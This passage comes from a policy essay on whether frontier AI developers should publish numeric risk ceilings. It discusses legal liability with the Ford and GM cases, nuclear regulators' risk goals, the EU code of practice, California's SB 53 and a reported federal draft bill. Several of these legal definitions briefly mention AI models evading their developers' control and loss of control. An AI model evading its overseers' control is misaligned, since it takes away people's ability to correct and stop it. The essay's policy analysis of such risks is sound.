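Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not. By this calculation alone, the victims could meet that standard only if the uplift was greater than 2. At an uplift of 3, the chance that their claim is true would be 67%. In a real case, the attackers' conversations with the model would probably matter much more than an average. But the example shows that an estimate can help the defence if it is low and the victims if it is high.

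### When a developer breaks its promise

A developer can also be liable without any catastrophe if it misleads people about whether it has met its published target. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. American consumer law prohibits deceptive claims more generally.

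The more precise a promise is, the easier it is to prove that a company broke it. Suppose a developer has published a ceiling of 1 in 500 and its staff estimate the risk from a new model at 1 in 300. If the company releases the model and announces that it stayed within the ceiling, an investigator needs only the published ceiling and the staff estimate to show that the announcement was false. If the company had promised to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is OpenAI's wording, the investigator would first have to establish what "sufficiently" meant.

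But a catastrophe wouldn't prove that the company had broken its promise. If 50 developers each posed a risk of exactly 1 in 500 a year, we would expect one catastrophe in ten years:

50 × 10 × 1/500 = 1

All 50 would have stayed within their ceilings. An investigator can usually prove only that a company misreported or ignored its own estimate, and a company can avoid that by reporting honestly. The good-faith exception should also protect a developer whose careful estimate turned out to be wrong. A developer is in greater danger if it publishes a ceiling and then never does the work needed to compare its models with it.

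Precise capability triggers, such as the test scores in xAI's and Magic's policies, create the same legal exposure as a risk number, but both companies published them. A developer could limit its exposure by publishing its risk ceiling as a goal instead of a promise.

### Not estimating the risk is no defence

Courts can hold a company liable for a danger it should have foreseen, so a company doesn't avoid liability by failing to look for dangers. In the experiment, 85% of people wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis.

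Viscusi notes that weighing risk against cost is central to the usual tests for negligence. Suppose a safeguard would reduce the yearly chance of an attack that causes $20 billion in damage from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 (all figures invented). The expected saving is

$20 billion × (1/500 − 1/1,000) = $20 million a year

If the safeguard costs $5 million a year, a developer that leaves it out looks negligent, whether or not it compared that cost with the expected harm. If the safeguard costs $100 million a year, a developer that made the comparison can use it to defend its decision to leave the safeguard out, while one that didn't has to reconstruct its reasons after the disaster. In principle, a sound analysis should therefore help a careful company, but Viscusi complains that juries often treat it as evidence against the company.

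GM's later history shows what can happen when a company avoids discussing risk. In 2014 it recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch that it had linked to 13 deaths. Its officials had learned to avoid words such as "defect", and Viscusi found no sign that anyone had systematically weighed the risk of the switch against the cost of replacing it. The recall cost an estimated $100 million. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $9.1 million per life, so preventing 13 deaths would have been worth $118 million, and even a simple analysis would have favoured a recall. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation scheme had accepted claims for 50 deaths, which raises the value of preventing them to $455 million. GM also paid a $35 million fine for failing to report the problem.

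Viscusi thinks GM probably stopped analysing such risks because of the earlier verdicts. This is also an inference about a company's motives, though a plausible one. If he is right, fear of liability made GM less able to notice a danger and didn't keep the company out of legal trouble.

AI developers that rely on capability triggers already create records of what they know. If criminals used Astra to shut down a hospital, for example, the hospital's lawyers could quote OpenAI's announcement that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity to show that the company knew what the model could do. The closest equivalent in the Pinto case is the crash tests, which were central to the court's finding that Ford knew of the danger. The most notorious document from the Pinto affair, a Ford calculation that valued each burn death at $200,000, was about fires in cars that roll over,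 not rear-end collisions. Viscusi says that lawyers still used it to portray the company as callous.

A developer that publishes its capability findings has already given up much of the legal protection it might have had from not knowing the risks. A published risk target would add evidence of how much harm the company was prepared to accept, which a capability trigger doesn't provide.

### Regulators' limits and safe harbours

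A company could more easily defend a ceiling that a regulator had set, because it could say that it hadn't chosen the acceptable number of deaths itself. Another case against Ford offers some support for this. Willie Miles suffered head and spinal injuries after part of a seat belt failed, and his lawyers attacked Ford for weighing the cost of repairs against the cost of lawsuits. A Texas court overturned the punitive award because the part was consistent with designs that the federal safety regulator had found acceptable.

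Viscusi's mock jurors gave the company no such credit for using the regulator's value for a life. One difference is that the regulator had accepted the kind of part Ford used, whereas in the experiment it had only supplied a number for the company's own calculation. An AI developer would probably face less legal risk if a regulator had reviewed its estimate and approved the release than if it had only borrowed an official ceiling. Even approval might not protect the developer. The Court of Appeals of California upheld the award against Ford partly because it thought that government safety standards had failed to protect consumers and that punitive damages were the most effective remedy left.

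Viscusi proposes a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. It would cover risk analyses that follow the federal government's procedures for assessing regulations and use the value the Department of Transportation assigns to a life. If such an analysis showed that a safety feature wasn't worth its cost, the company could present it in its defence, but the victims' lawyers couldn't introduce it against the company.

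For cars, a court could tell fairly easily whether an analysis qualified, since the government has already published both the procedure and the value. AI has no equivalent. A legislature could protect every estimate a developer made in good faith, but that might also protect a company that had shaded each step of its risk model slightly downwards. Or it could wait until a regulator had approved a method, but that would leave developers open to liability during the years when researchers most want them to practise estimating risk. As a compromise, it could protect estimates that the developer had given to a regulator before releasing the model, so that someone outside the company could object.

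Koessler and colleagues mention liability as one of the business risks that a company will weigh alongside its risk target, but they don't propose a safe harbour or any other answer to this problem. They want regulators to set the targets because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives, not to protect companies in court.

Some risk researchers' advice could make a company's legal position worse. If a developer used the discretion they allow to keep a capability trigger that it had found too lax, a memo recording that decision would be very useful to a victim's lawyer. The binding limit that Campos and colleagues propose would not allow that decision, so there would be none to record. A developer worried about lawsuits might therefore be safer with a binding limit than with one it could overrule, provided it obeyed the limit.

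## Who should decide how many deaths are acceptable

The Frontier Model Forum says that how much risk to accept is ultimately a question for public debate. Of the industry's stated reasons for having no risk target, this one depends least on the state of the science, because even a perfect estimate of the risk wouldn't settle how much is acceptable. The Forum's position could mean that companies shouldn't have the last word, which few people would dispute. It could also mean that companies needn't state a figure until society has agreed on one, which is much harder to defend.

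### The value judgements behind a number

Anyone who sets a maximum risk has to weigh possible deaths against benefits measured in other units. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators did this. The regulators took aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and divided company revenue, their measure of benefit to society, by the number of deaths. They then applied the same ratio to ships. To use invented figures, if airlines earned $100 billion a year and 100 people died in accidents, each death would correspond to $1 billion of revenue, so a shipping sector that earned $5 billion could have up to five deaths a year.

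Revenue would be a poor basis for deciding how many deaths from AI are acceptable. A developer could be allowed more deaths simply because it raised its prices, while a developer that gave away a model that sped up medical research would be allowed none. Koessler and colleagues make a similar point about fundamental scientific advances, whose value may never appear in a company's accounts.

In British nuclear practice, the cost of safeguards can influence how far an operator reduces a risk below the upper limit, but not whether the operator may exceed that limit. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues think a regulator should always consider benefits when it sets a limit, but they note that official guidance often rules them out once the limit is in force. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic instead weighs benefits against risks each time and has no fixed upper limit, so a large enough benefit could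 justify almost any risk.

Regulators must also decide how cautious to be when they aren't sure. A strict limit will sometimes block a harmless model, and a loose one will sometimes let a dangerous model through. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin of safety when the harm is severe and irreversible. Some regulators are also especially averse to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear regulator divides the permitted probability by the square of the accident's size, so an accident that is ten times as deadly must be a hundred times less likely:

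| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly probability | Expected deaths a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

A regulator that cared only about the expected number of deaths would keep the last column constant. It would allow the largest accident a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, while the Dutch limit is a hundred times stricter. No calculation can show which approach is right, and the choice would matter a lot for AI because safety frameworks deal almost entirely with large events.

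Finally, the people who might die have usually not agreed to the risk. Koessler and colleagues write that some regulators treat a risk as acceptable if everyone affected has consented. But nobody could get consent from everyone a pathogen might reach. Even consulting people is harder than it was for nuclear power. The US nuclear regulator's 1983 goals concerned people living within 1 mile and 50 miles of a plant, while a frontier model's users and victims could be anywhere.

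Spreading a risk over the whole world also makes it look tiny. Suppose a developer accepts a 1 in 500 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and that the victims could be any of the world's 8 billion inhabitants. The expected toll is two deaths a year, so each person's risk is

2 ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 4 billion a year

This is 4,000 times lower than the yearly risk of 1 in 1,000,000 that Britain's HSE considered broadly acceptable. But if everyone on Earth faced the HSE's level of risk, about 8,000 people would die from it each year. Even a very low limit on individual risk can therefore allow thousands of deaths a year, so a target for AI would also need to limit total harm.

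A limit on total deaths can still be unfair to some groups. US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI developer would have to decide, for example, whether a model that mainly endangered hospitals through cyberattacks should meet a stricter limit than one that endangered as many people elsewhere.

### The decisions companies already make

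Koessler and colleagues accept that these questions are hard for one person and harder for a whole society, but they reply that companies already answer them implicitly whenever they decide to train or release a model. For example, a company that deploys a system might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon, even if it never wrote that figure down and nobody agreed that it could take that risk.

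This is a good reply to the idea that companies should wait for public agreement, because they aren't waiting for it before releasing their models. Koessler and colleagues also think the difficulty is a reason to start the discussion early, so that people have time to do it properly.

A company that releases a model without being able to tell whether it adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 has decided that the benefits are worth a risk of unknown size. That is still a value judgement, and arguably a bolder one than choosing a number, but the reply doesn't show that companies have secretly chosen one. To publish a target, such a company would have to settle on a figure that its staff don't yet have in mind.

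Companies state some of these judgements in words. In its 2018 AI principles, Google said that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues consider this a very vague risk threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic aims to make sure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". Both companies are therefore weighing other people's gains and losses, but these statements don't show how many deaths either would accept for a given benefit.

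There is a better argument for companies to hesitate. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that very few systematically analyzed costs and benefits. If regulators treated AI the same way, the first figure a large developer published might become the official limit by default. That developer would have an incentive to choose a loose limit, because it gets much of the benefit of a release while outsiders bear much of the harm. This conflict of interest is also why Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy to set the limit.

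A developer could reduce this danger by publishing its figure as provisional, explaining the choice and inviting objections. In their 2025 recommendations on intolerable risk, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, urged companies and governments to aim for thresholds that are good rather than perfect, because data are limited and the technology changes quickly. They also covered harms such as discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, for which a death count would be of little use.

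### How two nuclear regulators reached numbers

When regulators in the United States and Britain began to set an acceptable level of risk for nuclear power, society had not agreed on one either. In both countries, a public body published a draft and revised it after hearing objections.

The American process followed the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The presidential commission that investigated it wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to be more explicit about how it traded safety against cost. In 1981 the NRC held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published draft goals for comment in 1982, adopted a revised version for a two-year trial in 1983, and issued its final policy statement in 1986.

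The NRC first stated two principles in words. A nuclear plant should not add significantly to the risks that people living nearby already face, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways to generate electricity. The agency then set numeric limits for the first principle. For people close to a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from other causes.

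Americans then had a risk of about 5 in 10,000 a year of dying in an accident, so the first goal came to

5/10,000 × 0.1% = 1 in 2 million a year

The cancer goal was about 1 in 500,000 a year.

People could accept this approach without agreeing on the value of a life, as long as they agreed that one-thousandth of an existing risk was a small addition. But someone still had to decide whose risk to count. The trial version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant, and the final version over everyone within 10 miles. The smaller area made the goal stricter because it left out many distant people whose low risk would have brought down the average.

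The commissioners still disagreed about the final policy. One of them, James Asselstine, objected that it did not say how much weight to give to preventing a meltdown and how much to containing its effects. A plant could meet the policy's numeric limit on harm to the public by having very few accidents or an excellent containment building. People who distrusted estimates of accident frequency or containment performance would want a plant to have both.

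The NRC made its numbers easier to agree on by limiting how they would be used. It called them goals and said they did not replace its existing rules, because estimates of risk were still too uncertain. One well-known set of estimates by nuclear engineers had already been criticised for understating its margins of error. Operators could therefore accept the goals without fearing that one calculation would close a plant, and critics could accept them because the other safety requirements stayed in place.

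In Britain the question came up at the 1983–85 public inquiry into a proposed reactor, Sizewell B. Its inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, thought public opinion should underlie judgements about risk, but that people had too little information to understand how the regulator made those judgements. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable level of risk. HSE did so in 1988, invited comments, and published a revised version in 1992.

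HSE compared its figures with everyday risks and also distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable" risks. In HSE's sense, people tolerate a risk when they live with it to get certain benefits and trust that somebody is controlling it properly and will keep trying to reduce it. This distinction let HSE state an upper limit without claiming that the public was content with every risk below it.

Comparisons with familiar risks have a weakness, however. Drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while people who live beside a reactor may not have chosen its risk or benefited from it. HSE's limit was also about 200 times higher than the NRC's goal for accidents, though the limit was the most risk anybody should bear and the goal was a level to aim for. HSE's lower figure of 1 in 1,000,000 is much closer to the American goals.

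Many other regulators use 1 in 1,000,000 a year for the risk to an individual, which is close to a consensus, but they disagree about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for events with 1,000 deaths. Britain treated a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Switzerland set the unacceptable level for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in 1 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. A government that wanted to copy a figure for AI would have to choose between such limits, in the area where regulators disagree most.

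The NRC could also ask whether nuclear power was at least as safe as coal power, because both produce electricity. No rival technology with a known death rate offers the benefits of frontier AI. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may therefore need to weigh costs and benefits systematically, which most of them have avoided doing.

The nuclear history supports the Forum's view that public institutions should make the final decision. It also shows that these institutions can propose a figure before the public agrees on one, and that a definite proposal gives people something to argue about. But the process took the NRC seven years after Three Mile Island, and AI developers might release dozens of new models in that time.

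### What the law requires in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act calls for measures against the systemic risks of general-purpose models to be proportionate to those risks, taking account of their severity and probability. The accompanying code of practice (2025) also requires developers that sign it to explain how they decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and to judge the overall risk.

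Capability tiers can satisfy this requirement. For the main dangers covered by the code, which include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, a developer must define its tiers by model capabilities and may add risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached.

The developer must also describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, justify why this method keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin. It can't justify the method by pointing to a capability alone, for the same reason that a capability trigger can't show when safeguards are good enough. The code doesn't say what probability of what harm would be acceptable, so European law leaves developers to make that value judgement and requires them to explain it.

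California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of several dangers, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that evades its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk. The law sets no maximum probability, and words such as "foreseeable" and "material" could cover a wide range of probabilities.

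The figure of 50 doesn't mean that California considers 49 deaths acceptable. It determines which events this law covers, and a smaller incident could still lead to lawsuits or prosecutions. It works like the severity thresholds in company policies, and these differ enormously:

| Document | Deaths or injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
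| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" event | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No figure | No figure |

Anthropic says in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It does not adopt any statutory definition. It cites SB 53 as an example of a law with specific thresholds, and says it addresses such requirements in separate compliance documents.

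There is a reasonable case for not tying the policy to a legal threshold. A policy designed to prevent the collapse of global systems might lose focus if it also had to cover every incident with 51 injuries, and Anthropic would have to rewrite it whenever a legislature chose a different figure. But the footnote leaves Anthropic to decide how bad a catastrophe must be, in the document that guides its most important safety decisions. It is uncertain whether Anthropic's plain meaning would cover an attack that killed 500 people, which would clearly be catastrophic under Californian law.

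### Proposals for a federal law

The same figures reappeared in a draft federal bill in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico and Reuters, Anthropic's representatives had been presenting the draft to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the wording mirrors California laws, including SB 53.

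The draft's list of causes is narrower than California's. As reported, it doesn't include chemical weapons, so a model that helped someone produce a nerve agent might fall outside it. The draft's figures would also matter more, because they would limit the government's power to stop a model, while California's help define the risks that a developer must assess and report.

The draft gives no probability either, and the word "imminent" could matter more than the number of deaths. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing 60 deaths within a month, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths within the next five years (invented figures). The expected number of deaths is 6 for the first model and 1,000 for the second, but only the first danger is imminent in the ordinary sense of the word. Koessler and colleagues point out that developing a biological weapon may take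 several years, so a model could give an attacker decisive help long before anyone would call the attack imminent.

Without a numeric limit to settle the question, several people would share the decision. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically assess developers and their models, and would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. To stop a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend it, and no other federal agency could make that request. Because the law would give no figure, the judge would in effect decide how likely 50 deaths must be before the government may act.

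The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator might still hope to be hired again, which is a reason for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator. The draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of serious incidents.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill reflected proposals the company had published earlier in the year and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". This fits the preference for outside oversight in Anthropic's own policy. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier developers had gone. He also thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

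Others object to companies having so much influence over the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders in September. They asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and to let states go beyond the federal rules. Their letter doesn't propose a maximum risk.

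*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a plan that circulated in November, takes the same side in more detail. It is unsigned, so it is hard to tell whose interests it reflects or who backs it politically. Under the plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each. These would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would publish the levels and safeguards within six months and test them against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the companies and check the safeguards while a model was still in development.

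The plan gives no number of deaths and no probability. It is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories, which sort facilities or work by danger and attach safeguards to each level. Anthropic's original safety levels had much the same structure. The government could therefore take the decision away from companies and still choose something close to a capability trigger. This would answer the complaint that developers set their own rules, but officials would still have to judge how much risk should remain once the safeguards were in place. They could do so privately, as companies do now, or publish a draft figure, as the NRC and HSE did.

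A new Congress may make this choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but that what they would do about AI was still unclear. According to Business Today, Democrats have largely resisted overriding state safeguards, so the part of Anthropic's draft that would override them could face difficulty. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

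That result gives politicians a reason to act, but they can't work out from it what level of risk to allow. Voters may have been thinking about jobs, electricity prices or catastrophes, and some may have wanted fewer restrictions. For a survey to inform a risk target, researchers would have to ask about a particular harm, period and probability, and tell people what they would give up to reduce the risk.

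The wording of the question would also need care. "A 1 in 4 billion chance that you will die this year" and "a 1 in 500 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people this year" can describe the same risk, as in the example above, but people might well accept the first and reject the second. A regulator that used only one of these descriptions would partly decide the answer through its choice of wording.
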